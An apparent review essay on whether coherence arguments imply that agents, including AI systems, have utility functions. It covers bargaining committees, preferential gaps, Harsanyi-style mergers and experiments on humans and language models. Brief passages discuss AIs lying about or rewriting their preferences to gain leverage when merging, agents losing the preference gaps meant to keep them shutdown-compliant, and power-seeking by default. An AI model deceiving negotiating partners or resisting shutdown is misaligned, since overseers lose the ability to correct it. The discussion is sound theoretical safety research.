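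If people care only about their own world, the machine should wait and then make what they want. But they might also care about what the machine would have made in the other world, for instance because someone in their world runs a detailed simulation of that other world. Demski calls hypotheses with this feature nosy neighbours. The table gives the expected utility of each policy with and without this feature.

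| Policy | People care about their own world | People care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the second case, an updateless machine that maximises expected utility makes rainbows everywhere, even after it has learned that people value puppies.

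Demski's solution is to let the hypotheses bargain. Their fallback is what a machine that updates would do, which here is to make whatever people turn out to value. The machine then looks for the policy with the highest value of

(puppy hypothesis's gain over the fallback) × (rainbow hypothesis's gain over the fallback).

This is the Nash rule that Garrabrant's couple used to choose a city, with a different fallback. As one reader noticed, the rule has to exclude policies that do worse than the fallback under both hypotheses, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

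The fallback gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so the machine stays with the fallback and makes what people value. The result changes if each world is better suited to making what is valuable under the other hypothesis. Suppose the machine can make one unit of puppies or three of rainbows in the puppy world, and one unit of rainbows or three of puppies in the rainbow world, with every unit worth 1. The fallback gives each hypothesis 1. If the machine makes rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, each hypothesis gets 3, a gain of 2, so the product of the gains is 2 × 2 = 4, the highest available.

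Geometric UDT is still compatible with a utility function. Its policies are Pareto-optimal, so theorems like Wald's guarantee that they maximise expected utility for some set of prior probabilities. Demski calls these the fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior that represents what the machine believes. In the original example, the fair prior must give puppies a probability *p* for which

180 × *p* = 200 × (1 − *p*),

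so *p* is 10/19, or about 53%. With that prior, however, all four policies have the same expected utility, about 94.7. The utility function permits the machine's policy, but only the bargain explains why the machine chooses it over the other three.

One reader thought the machine should make rainbows everywhere. If people care equally about both worlds whichever hypothesis is true, there is no point in finding out which world they are in, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even split represented what people want. But if it represents ignorance of their true values, a machine that made only rainbows might ignore those values completely, and he wants to rule that out. Geometric UDT protects against this, but if people do value rainbows in both worlds, it gives only 100, while making rainbows everywhere gives 200. It guarantees each hypothesis at least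 as much value as the fallback, which can be far less than the best available policy would give.

The method also has trouble with hypotheses that are exact opposites. Neither can gain without hurting the other, so the product of gains is zero for every permitted policy, even one that would benefit all the remaining hypotheses. Demski expects machine-learning methods to produce such pairs often. He suggests looking for a policy that is Pareto-optimal for a large coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that the coalition very probably includes the true one.

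Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply bargaining to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat her as several parts, each committed to a different theory. With Nash's rule, the outcome can depend on whether the parts bargain over each decision separately or over all of them together. Suppose one part cares mostly about what the person eats and another mostly about where she gives money. Each can give way on the question it cares less about if they settle both together, but they can't make that trade if they settle them separately. Bargaining over every decision at once allows more such compromises, but it is rarely practical.

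## Whether bargaining turns a committee into a utility maximiser

Some deals between a committee's members would give the committee the single ranking it lacks. Wentworth argued in 2019 that a committee can avoid sure losses without a utility function, but Nate Soares later persuaded him that intelligent members would not leave it without one. If so, such a committee would eventually become a utility maximiser.

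Soares retells his conversation with Wentworth in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Suppose someone offers two trades to a market made up of Alice and Bob. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would be two peppers up and Bob would be where he started, so she could give him one pepper and both would gain.

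Soares thinks intelligent traders would find such deals even if they couldn't pay each other. Suppose Alice and Bob know that someone will offer them one of two equally likely trades. One gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept either, each can expect to gain about $500,000. Wentworth pointed out that a person's pancreas and thalamus don't make such deals. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses, but his claim is about agents clever enough to notice the gains they are missing.

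### Giving up a veto

Wentworth and Lorell worked out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, with themselves as a committee choosing a pizza.

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility for David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David get a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so each could gain by agreeing to give up his veto if the other does too.

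Whether a simple exchange of vetoes works depends on how likely each offer is. Suppose John and David expect one offer, with a 10% chance that it is anchovy while they hold mushroom and a 30% chance that it is pepperoni while they hold anchovy. If both give up their vetoes, John's expected gain is 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, but David's is 0.1 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.1, so David refuses.

They can solve this by randomising. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3, decided by a draw as soon as they sign. Each swap then happens 10% of the time. They end up with mushroom less often, pepperoni more often and anchovy as often as before, and each gains 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

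If the draw goes against David, the committee ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If it doesn't, anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked relative to each other, but both are now above mushroom and below sausage. With only these five pizzas to choose from, we can treat the two as tied, so a utility function fits the committee's choices either way.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this. Whenever a committee prefers A to B but can't rank C against either, some randomised contract makes A more likely and B less likely without changing the chance of C. The members therefore have a reason to keep signing contracts until no such trio is left, and by then a utility function fits the committee's preferences. Adding a dollar to the pepperoni pizza while it is still unranked against anchovy, for example, would create a new trio and give the members something to bargain over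 again.

One reader noticed that the contract can still miss sure gains. If a committee starts with mushroom and is offered anchovy and then pepperoni, it reaches pepperoni only a third of the time. Wentworth answered that the contract only has to be an improvement, not the best one possible, because any improvement shows that the original preferences were not the best the members could do.

Even if this is right, it produces only an ordinal utility function, which ranks pizzas but not gambles. When another reader asked about independence, Wentworth said he hadn't looked into it much. The reader suspected that the commitments that restore completeness might undermine independence. Garrabrant's example of a couple who violate independence by keeping an agreement gives this suspicion some support.

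### Why the members might not sign

The two members have to bargain over the contract, because any probability between 1/6 and 2/3 for David's concession would leave both better off. Each has a reason to misstate what he wants or which offers he expects. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about this problem. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they trade whenever both would benefit.

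Members may also care about the procedure. Someone who dislikes haggling or letting a random draw settle things may prefer to leave gaps in the committee's preferences rather than sign a contract that fills them. And if nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, John gets nothing for his concession. Wentworth accepts that the argument is weaker in such cases, because the committee is then indifferent between filling the gap and leaving it.

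Side payments inside a single mind may be even harder. One critic of Soares compared a payment between two distant parts of a mind to a villager in medieval France trying to send $10 to a villager in China. The payment has to pass through many intermediaries, each of whom must find it worthwhile. A mind might manage this for one important trade, but not for every trade that would help.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that if traders in a market are missing gains they could share, a third party could earn a commission by arranging a contract to capture them. They therefore ask why economists who say that most markets have no representative agent haven't become rich this way. One possible answer is that such contracts would cost more to arrange and enforce than they are worth, in which case a market can remain without a utility function indefinitely.

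### Foresight instead of a contract

Thornley objected in the comments that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only committees that judge one trade at a time. His own rule stops an agent from trading an egg and a dollar for an album and then trading the album for the egg alone. Under a similar rule for future options, an agent never settles for something worse than what it will be able to get. Suppose a committee holds mushroom, prefers pepperoni to it, and knows that it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. It will make at least the first trade. It may then keep the anchovy or take the pepperoni, since it can't rank them, but it won't be left with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. The committee needs no contract to avoid that loss, and its preferences stay incomplete.

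If the committee doesn't foresee the second offer, it doesn't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. In Thornley's view, the argument applies only when something with foresight, such as a designer, shapes an agent that has none. A designer who wants the agent to have gaps in its preferences can leave them in. Thornley wants these gaps so that people can shut the agent down.

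Wentworth replied that an agent may think about the future without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley's answer was to apply the rule to lotteries. Suppose that after a swap from mushroom to anchovy, an offer of pepperoni will follow with probability *q*, and the committee would accept it. The swap is worth 3 − *q* to David, which is always more than the 1 he gets from mushroom. To John it is worth

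*q* × 3 + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 1 + 2*q*,

compared with 2 for mushroom. If *q* is at least 1/2, the rule requires the swap. If *q* is lower, John expects to lose, so the committee has a gap and may do either.

A reader thought that keeping the mushroom would still be a mistake, because swapping leads either to pepperoni, which is better, or to anchovy, which is unranked. Thornley showed that this reasoning leads to a cycle. It implies that an album is better than a coin toss between the album minus a dollar and an egg plus a dollar, because one result is worse than the album and the other is unranked. Similarly, that coin toss is better than the egg, the egg is better than a second coin toss between the egg minus a dollar and the album plus a dollar, and the second coin toss is better than the album.

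Thornley also argued that filling a gap need not help an agent without foresight. Suppose half of its choices between egg and album are ones where taking the album would later have brought it the egg and a dollar. In the other half, taking the egg would later have brought it the album and a dollar. If it takes the egg with probability *p*, it misses a gain with probability

0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5,

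whatever *p* is. If the first kind of choice makes up 60% of the total, a policy of always taking the album reduces the figure to 40%, but only foresight can reduce it further.

Wentworth thinks that small examples like these tacitly give most possible trades a probability of zero, and that the exceptions would matter less in a world full of opportunities. However, Petersen proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid such losses in decision trees of any size, so the size of the world alone can't settle the question.

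Thornley also concedes that an agent might let its gaps close, even though they do it no harm. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to protect that preference, because without it the agent might choose Y. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason, because if it came to prefer X, it would choose X, which it was already willing to do. Thornley has considered training agents to keep their current pattern of preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on that.

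### Harsanyi's theorem and efficient mergers

Suppose two agents with utility functions want to merge into one. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and its members all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members'. But the theorem assumes that the group satisfies the axioms, so it can't show that a group must have a utility function.

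Another argument assumes only that the merged agent's policy is Pareto-optimal. Critch and Russell (2017) prove a version of it in *Servant of Many Masters*. We can plot each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The merged agent can toss a weighted coin to choose between any two policies, so it can reach every point on the line segment between them, which makes the region of possible points convex. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this region, where we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives a weight for each person's expected utility, and no other policy has a higher weighted sum of the two.

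The weights can change with the options, so this does not prove that efficient groups must maximise utility. When Garrabrant's couple choose between Boston and Atlanta alone, they choose Boston, which fits a weighted sum only if Alice's utility counts at most twice as much as Bob's. When there is an 80% chance of California, they choose Atlanta, which fits only if hers counts at least twice as much. Weights of exactly two to one would allow both choices, but only because the two cities then tie. So a weighted sum can describe any efficient policy once the members have chosen it, but may not predict what they would choose from different options.

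### Ngo's cakes

Ngo thinks weighted sums are also a poor way to share things. Suppose Alice and Bob each value the tenth cake as much as the first. The merged agent then gives every cake to whichever of them has the more heavily weighted utility. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to who gets the cakes, and the slightest incentive could lead it to take all of Alice's and give them to Bob.

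Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide which of them the agent will serve. With ten cakes, each could then expect five. Ngo objects that an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, and that whoever loses the toss will want to back out. A defender of merging can reply that Alice and Bob choose the toss while they are still two agents, so the agent only has to maximise utility afterwards.

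The problem also depends on the utilities being straight lines. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, the outer edge of the region is curved, and each pair of weights gives a single division. With equal weights they get five cakes each, and if Alice's utility counts double, she gets eight and Bob gets two.

Even if Alice's and Bob's utilities are linear in cakes, a merger can benefit both when cakes are sometimes easier to provide for one than for the other. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent's ingredients will make either twelve cakes for Alice or six for Bob, and otherwise they will make either six for Alice or twelve for Bob. If the agent always splits the ingredients equally, each can expect (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 cakes. If it bakes only for whoever would get more cakes, each can expect 6. One of them will get nothing, but both prefer this arrangement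 beforehand.

Ngo accepted these points but said the approach quickly breaks down when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. He compared merging to a marriage in which one spouse makes every decision and gives proper weight to what the other wants. This would be efficient, but the other spouse would refuse, because someone with that much power has little reason to keep considering anyone else. So each keeps control of some decisions, even though their actions will sometimes clash when they haven't had time to talk. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiencies of democracy for the same reason. On this view, the committee is stable because its members don't trust the single agent that would replace it.

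### Secure joint construction

Wei Dai described a way for AI systems to solve the problem of trust, called secure joint construction, which he credits to Tim Freeman. Two AIs negotiate a decision procedure and build a new machine together, each watching to make sure that the machine runs the procedure. They then hand over all their resources to it and shut down. One sceptic found it far from obvious that this would work and asked for a formal example with two simple programs.

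Ngo thinks watching the new machine being built helps only if the AIs' programs contain explicit utility functions that the machine can combine. If the AIs are neural networks that nobody can interpret, watching doesn't reveal what they want. An AI could also gain by lying. It might say it gets very angry without cake, then rebuild itself so that this is true, and enter the merger with a stronger claim to the cake.

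Dai suggested that the two sides could work out each other's original goals from records of how each was trained. Ngo doubted this, because as AIs get better at detecting deception they also get better at deceiving. Another participant thought AIs might learn to open their internal workings to inspection when the other side does the same. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes chose not to catch each other's spies, who could report during a false alarm that no attack was under way.

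Dai warns that if merging works, agents with utility functions could easily join forces. Everyone else, including humans and AIs that share human values, would then have an incentive to adopt utility functions too, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. They might do so before they understood what their utility functions should be. This pressure could turn structured agents into utility maximisers even if, as Thornley argues, they lose nothing by having gaps in their preferences.

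Ngo first thought that AIs with explicit utility functions wouldn't be competitive enough for this to matter. He then considered companies, which merge fairly easily because they all aim roughly to increase shareholder value, and kingdoms that united through royal marriages because only the rulers' interests counted. He concluded that the worry is reasonable, but that merging depends more on having goals that others can read than on having a utility function. He still has some hope that agents will resist the pressure, since few want their goals simplified and the universe has plenty of resources to share.

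### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem applies to groups whose members agree on the probabilities. The economist Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that if members differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities, a group can satisfy Savage's axioms and respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one member's preferences. This is partly because people can agree on an act for opposite reasons, as they do when they bet against each other.

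Critch and Russell give an example in which a robot can split a cake between Alice and Bob or give it all to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

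No fixed weights lead the robot to act this way once it has seen the cake. If the weights add up to 1, splitting always scores 20. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30 times her weight, so it is best only if her weight is at least 2/3. The same is true for Bob, and their weights can't both be that high.

Critch and Russell prove that an efficient agent must instead change the weights as it learns. It multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the agent has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice everything now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting and 3 for giving Bob everything. If each had been only 60% sure, Alice's weight would be 0.6 and giving her everything would score 18, so the robot would split the cake. When Alice and Bob have the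 same beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

The robot still maximises expected utility, but in an odd sense. It behaves like an agent that is unsure whether Alice's beliefs are true and only Alice matters, or Bob's beliefs are true and only Bob matters. Its starting weights are the probabilities of these two possibilities, and it updates them by Bayes' rule. As a result, it gives more weight to the interests of whoever forecasts more accurately.

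The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Their agreement can also give one of them almost complete control. If ten separate observations each turn out the way Alice thought 90% likely and Bob thought 10% likely, her weight becomes about 3.5 billion times his. Bob agreed because he expected to win, but by then he has good reason to want the agreement undone. Ngo still sees this work as support for coalitional agency, because members who bet their influence on their forecasts behave much like the traders in his proposed prediction markets.

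## Whether having a utility function predicts behaviour

An agent may end up with a utility function, through bargaining or otherwise. Whether that lets us predict its behaviour depends on what it assigns utilities to. If it assigns them to pizzas or cities, we can expect it to choose the same way when the same options come up again. If it assigns them to complete histories of the world, including its own actions, we can't expect anything in particular, because any behaviour fits some function of that kind.

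### A robot that only twitches

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any agent maximises some utility function, whatever it does. Suppose we know what an agent would do after every possible history. We can assign utility 1 to the action it would take after each history, and 0 to every other action. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less, so the agent maximises this utility function.

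Suppose a robot is programmed to twitch left, right and right, no matter what happens around it. Under a utility function that gives one point for each programmed twitch, it scores 3 over those three seconds. It would have scored 0 if it had spent them plugging itself in and recharging. Nobody can money-pump the robot either, because if someone takes its battery while it twitches, the loss is part of the history it ranks highest.

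Shah also describes an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and another that follows a table of randomly generated actions. Like the twitching robot, neither seems to be trying to achieve anything. All three could still be intelligent in a sense, since the robot, for example, might have an accurate model of the world that doesn't affect its twitches.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content, because most of its axioms concern lotteries. But if no chance is involved and we see only the one history the agent chose, we can always satisfy the axioms by ranking that history first.

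Shah disputes the inference from intelligence to danger. The worry that an expected utility maximiser would gather resources and resist changes to its goals depends on its having goals in the ordinary sense. The worry that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe does not apply to every slight error. If the function gives each history a 1 or a 0, one such error would be to give a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. Shah thinks people may well build goal-directed AI, and denies only that intelligence by itself implies it.

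It is hard to learn anything from past choices because many different utility functions can fit them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Her utility function may rank apples above oranges, or it may assign 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Both functions fit what she bought, but only the first helps us guess what she will buy next week.

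### Values for final states only

Wentworth and Lorell reply that coherence was never about utility functions over arbitrary things. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), they consider a world without chance, in which an agent takes a fixed number of steps and only the final state has value. They prove that some policies in this world are optimal only if every final state has the same value.

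For example, suppose a robot can move between a kitchen, a hall and an office, reaching any room from any other in one step. Its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there, though it could have reached the hall or the office. So if the policy is optimal, neither of those rooms is better than the kitchen. The same reasoning applies when the robot starts in the hall or the office, so the policy is optimal only if all three rooms have equal value. By contrast, a policy of always going to the office is optimal if the office is worth most.

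The twitching robot never leaves its room, so the theorem excludes it too, unless it doesn't matter where the robot ends up. The result also holds approximately. If staying put is always within some small amount of the best available value, no two rooms can differ in value by more than that amount.

The theorem assumes that the earlier steps have no value of their own. If the robot got a point for every second it didn't move, staying put would be optimal. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, and conclude that coherence restricts only agents that are trying to affect something far from their present choices, usually in the future. They also warn that the proof fails if the agent is unsure what state it is in.

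An agent with preferential gaps can also fail the theorem's test without wasting anything. Suppose the possible final states are an egg, the same egg with a dollar, and an album. In some situations the agent takes the album over either egg option, and in others it takes either egg option over the album. Under the theorem, such reversals count as ties, so the agent's policy fits only if all three states have the same value, even though the agent always takes the dollar when choosing between the two egg options. Yet the agent need never end up with less than it could have had, as Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems*.

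### Stored values that must agree

Wentworth's earlier *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) examines an agent's internal workings. It starts with programs that cache their results to avoid recalculating them. If a program is caching a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, something has corrupted the cache. We can tell this from those three entries alone.

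An agent that plans ahead can store values in the same way. In Wentworth's example, a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Only the final number earns points. Each turn offers four operations:

- Double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone.
- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- Halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

From 23, the player can reach 23, 25, 22 or 70. The value of holding 23 with five turns left must equal the highest value among those four numbers with four turns left. If those values are 40, 55, 31 and 62, then 23 is worth 62 with five turns left. A player who has cached a value of 80 for it may go out of their way to reach 23 and then do worse than they expected.

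This condition, called a Bellman equation, is the same whatever value the player places on the final numbers, so we can look for inconsistencies without knowing what the player wants. Wentworth thinks people's learned values often contain such inconsistencies. For example, someone who keeps hearing that spreading a certain message is important may come to value spreading it, whether or not this serves anything else they care about.

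Wentworth concludes that an agent doesn't maximise any utility function over final outcomes if its stored values break the condition, which is slightly too strong. Adding 10 to every value stored for a particular turn breaks the condition, but the player still makes the same choices because the comparisons between those values haven't changed. A broken condition is therefore a reason to suspect waste, but we have to look at the choices to confirm it.

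This example also depends on giving the intermediate steps no value. If the player gets 80 − 62 = 18 points just for holding 23 with five turns left, the supposed mistake is the correct choice. Wentworth explains to a reader that, for any stored values, some set of short-term rewards will justify them.

### Money as a measuring stick

Another reply is to count a resource such as money as part of the outcome. The academic who paid three bribes and ended up with her original contract may have a utility function over histories of swaps. But if she would always rather have more money with the same contract, she can't have a utility function over contracts and money. The resource provides a common measure for different decisions because the amounts spent on them add up and having more is better, other things being equal.

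This reply covers more than deliberate trades. A bacterium looking for food has limited energy, so we can ask whether it could have found as much food with less energy. But we have to assume that the agent doesn't care how it uses the resource. Someone who flies to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip. It can also be hard to say what counts as a resource for an unfamiliar kind of agent.

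Each reply therefore adds a premise about which outcomes count, and coherence alone can't justify that premise. Some defenders of the standard view say that training can. If developers grade an AI on its results, it will do badly whenever it goes in circles, so training should remove any preference for doing so. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on facts about how people build AI and leaves open which results the AI will come to care about. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still need a theory that could predict an AI's effective utility function from its training.

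If we know which outcomes matter to an agent, we can sometimes predict its behaviour without knowing its goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers agents with random utility functions, where each outcome has the same chance of getting any given utility. Suppose such an agent can enter a room that locks behind it or a corridor that leads to three other rooms, and only the final room matters. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be its favourite, so it takes the corridor with probability 3/4. If complete histories matter instead, and the agent can twitch in three different ways in the locked room, each choice leads to three possible histories and the probability falls to 1/2.

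Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour, which also depends on its beliefs. A robot that wants to reach the office will take a detour if it thinks the hall is blocked. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows when we can rule out a decision in a new situation for an agent that roughly maximises expected utility. We can do so if some alternative is better by more than a set margin under every world model the agent might have, given its past behaviour. If those models disagree enough, we may not be able to rule out any decision.

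### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes a weaker claim than the standard view, which is that coherence may make some kinds of behaviour more likely even if it permits every kind. An agent whose behaviour fits some utility function may still be in conflict with itself. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably move once its couple settle their argument.

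In another of Grace's examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they had at $5. Some utility function ranks this sequence of purchases first. But if the assistant really wants a good membership and a low price, and has weighed them differently each time, it has a reason to change its behaviour.

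Grace expects such changes to leave an agent with much the same concerns and fewer conflicts between them. An agent that might or might not buy a red ball when the price is between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting some exact sequence of purchases. It would then waste less and pursue balls more effectively, so it would look more goal-directed. The pressure to change could come from the agent itself, from its makers or from competition.

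The ball example is less convincing than the gym example. An agent with no fixed price between ten and fifteen may have a preferential gap, which needn't lead it to waste anything, so it doesn't have to settle on twelve to avoid waste.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists the conditions an agent must meet to reform itself. It must notice the inconsistency, and the likely losses must be large enough to bother with. It must then respond by changing its preferences rather than accepting the losses, and be able to make the change. None of this applies to something without preferences, and the twitching robot may not have any.

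### Values that depend on context

The pseudonymous essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) doubts that this pressure leads to a single fixed utility function over states of the world. It draws on shard theory, in which a learning agent acquires many separate influences on its decisions, called shards. Rewards strengthen a shard in the kinds of situation where it helped, and it may stay inactive in others. Mammals, for instance, seem to value play and friendship for their own sake, although these evolved because they helped animals reproduce. The author calls the argument speculative.

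Values that vary with context can still cause waste. Suppose someone spends an hour shopping around to save $10 on groceries, then pays $30 for a taxi that saves an hour. She is $20 poorer and has gained no time. She can fix this by using the same price for her time in both cases, without deciding how much an hour is worth compared with a friendship. One reader of the essay expects learning agents to develop in this way. Their shards would stop interfering with each other, but the agents would not make themselves maximise one function, because doing so would conflict with their present values.

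Another reader pointed out that these agents might still build a separate machine that maximises one function. The author replied that nobody knows how to design a capable machine of that kind, and that people get capable systems only through a search process such as training. The reader thought that people or AIs might learn to design one within a few years, for example by adding to an existing mind a step that scores its plans against a fixed goal.

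### Whether shared rules are empty too

Shah's objection also applies to the structural view. The twitching robot runs a single program, and the agent with the table of random actions takes all its decisions from that table. Every agent has a shared structure if any rule counts as one.

Some of the proposed structures rule out very little. Any behaviour fits some policy, and unanimous committees rule out only cyclic preferences. Thornley's rule seems stricter, because it forbids an agent that has turned down an egg plus a dollar from taking the egg alone. But the rule wouldn't apply if the agent counts an egg received in exchange for an album as different from an egg it had all along. So this rule, too, needs a premise about which differences between outcomes count.

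A rule is more informative if it is short and someone states it before seeing the choices it is meant to explain. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a similar standard for goals, under which a mouse has the goal of reaching some cheese to the extent that we predict its movements well by supposing that it is trying to get there. If the mouse turns left twice and finds the cheese, it may have been looking for cheese or following a rule to turn left. We can move the cheese to find out. They object that there are always more such questions. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and might want to eat it now or just to have it. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The same difficulty arises in deciding exactly which rule an agent follows.

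We can sometimes predict behaviour from an agent's decision procedure as well as from its past choices. For example, we can read a committee's voting procedure or the program that controls a farmer's pump, and work out what it would do in a new situation. We could do the same with a utility function if an agent contained one and computed with it. Shah expects an agent like that to be goal-directed in most cases, since a function that fits inside an agent has to be fairly simple.

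## What people and AI models do

Grace argues that inconsistency makes agents lose things they want, which pushes them to change. If so, people who see their own inconsistencies should mostly correct them, and more capable AI models should be more consistent than weaker ones. Researchers have tested both predictions, with mixed results.

### Violations that people keep

Many people make the Allais choices, but this doesn't show whether they would stand by them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, gave 237 people in Bonn, mostly students, the chance to reconsider choices that broke one of four axioms:

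- Transitivity.
- Stochastic dominance: prefer a lottery that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money, and a better chance of reaching some amount.
- Consistency: treat two lotteries alike if they give the same chances of the same payoffs.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a payoff with the same probability, changing that payoff in both must not change which is preferred. This is close to Savage's sure-thing principle.

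In the experiment, subjects first read an explanation of each axiom and decided whether to have a later choice made for them according to that axiom. They then chose between the two lotteries in each of 20 pairs, with prizes of up to €60. Finally, they saw their choices next to the choices each axiom implied, and could change their own choices, their decision about the axiom, or both. A random draw then picked one decision to determine their pay.

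The experimenters chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms. In this example, one random draw decides the payoffs of all three lotteries.

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery 2 | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery 3 | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates regret may prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1, which could leave them with €5 instead of €14. They may also prefer Lottery 3 to Lottery 2, which could leave them with €3 instead of €9. But they may prefer Lottery 1 to Lottery 3, which could leave them with €9 instead of €24. In an earlier study with smaller prizes, 21 of 100 people made these three choices.

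Herweg and colleagues counted a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the subject corrected the choices and ended up wanting the axiom to determine their choices. They counted it as deliberate if the subject kept violating the axiom and ended up rejecting it. Other combinations, such as endorsing an axiom while continuing to violate it, were unclear.

The experiment tested 237 subjects on four axioms, which gave 948 cases to classify. In 59% of them the subject never broke the axiom, and in 25% the subject broke it in a way the experimenters could interpret. About 70% of those violations were deliberate, including 91% for branch independence and 73% for transitivity, but only 45% for stochastic dominance. The experimenters could classify just under half of the subjects individually. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and about half did so only deliberately.

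This way of counting makes violations more likely to be classed as deliberate. If a subject rejected an axiom at the start, broke it, and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything, the violation counts as deliberate. It counts as a mistake only if the subject corrects it. Tiredness can't explain all the deliberate cases, since in 29% of them the subject changed their mind about the axiom. But when the experimenters counted only people who had endorsed the axiom at the start, the deliberate share fell to 43% for transitivity and 63% for branch independence. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck had used that restriction in an experiment published in 2022 and found mostly mistakes.

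Even the lower figures are evidence against the idea that sensible people give up their violations once someone points them out. But they don't show that something other than a utility function makes these people's choices coherent, because a utility function may fit many of the choices if regret counts as part of the outcome. The experiment also provides no evidence about preferential gaps, because the subjects had to choose one lottery from every pair.

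### Utilities fitted to forced choices

The best-known evidence that AI models have utility functions comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models many pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

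To turn these frequencies into utilities, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below *z*. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. If they also predict other choices well, the model's answers come close to following a single ranking.

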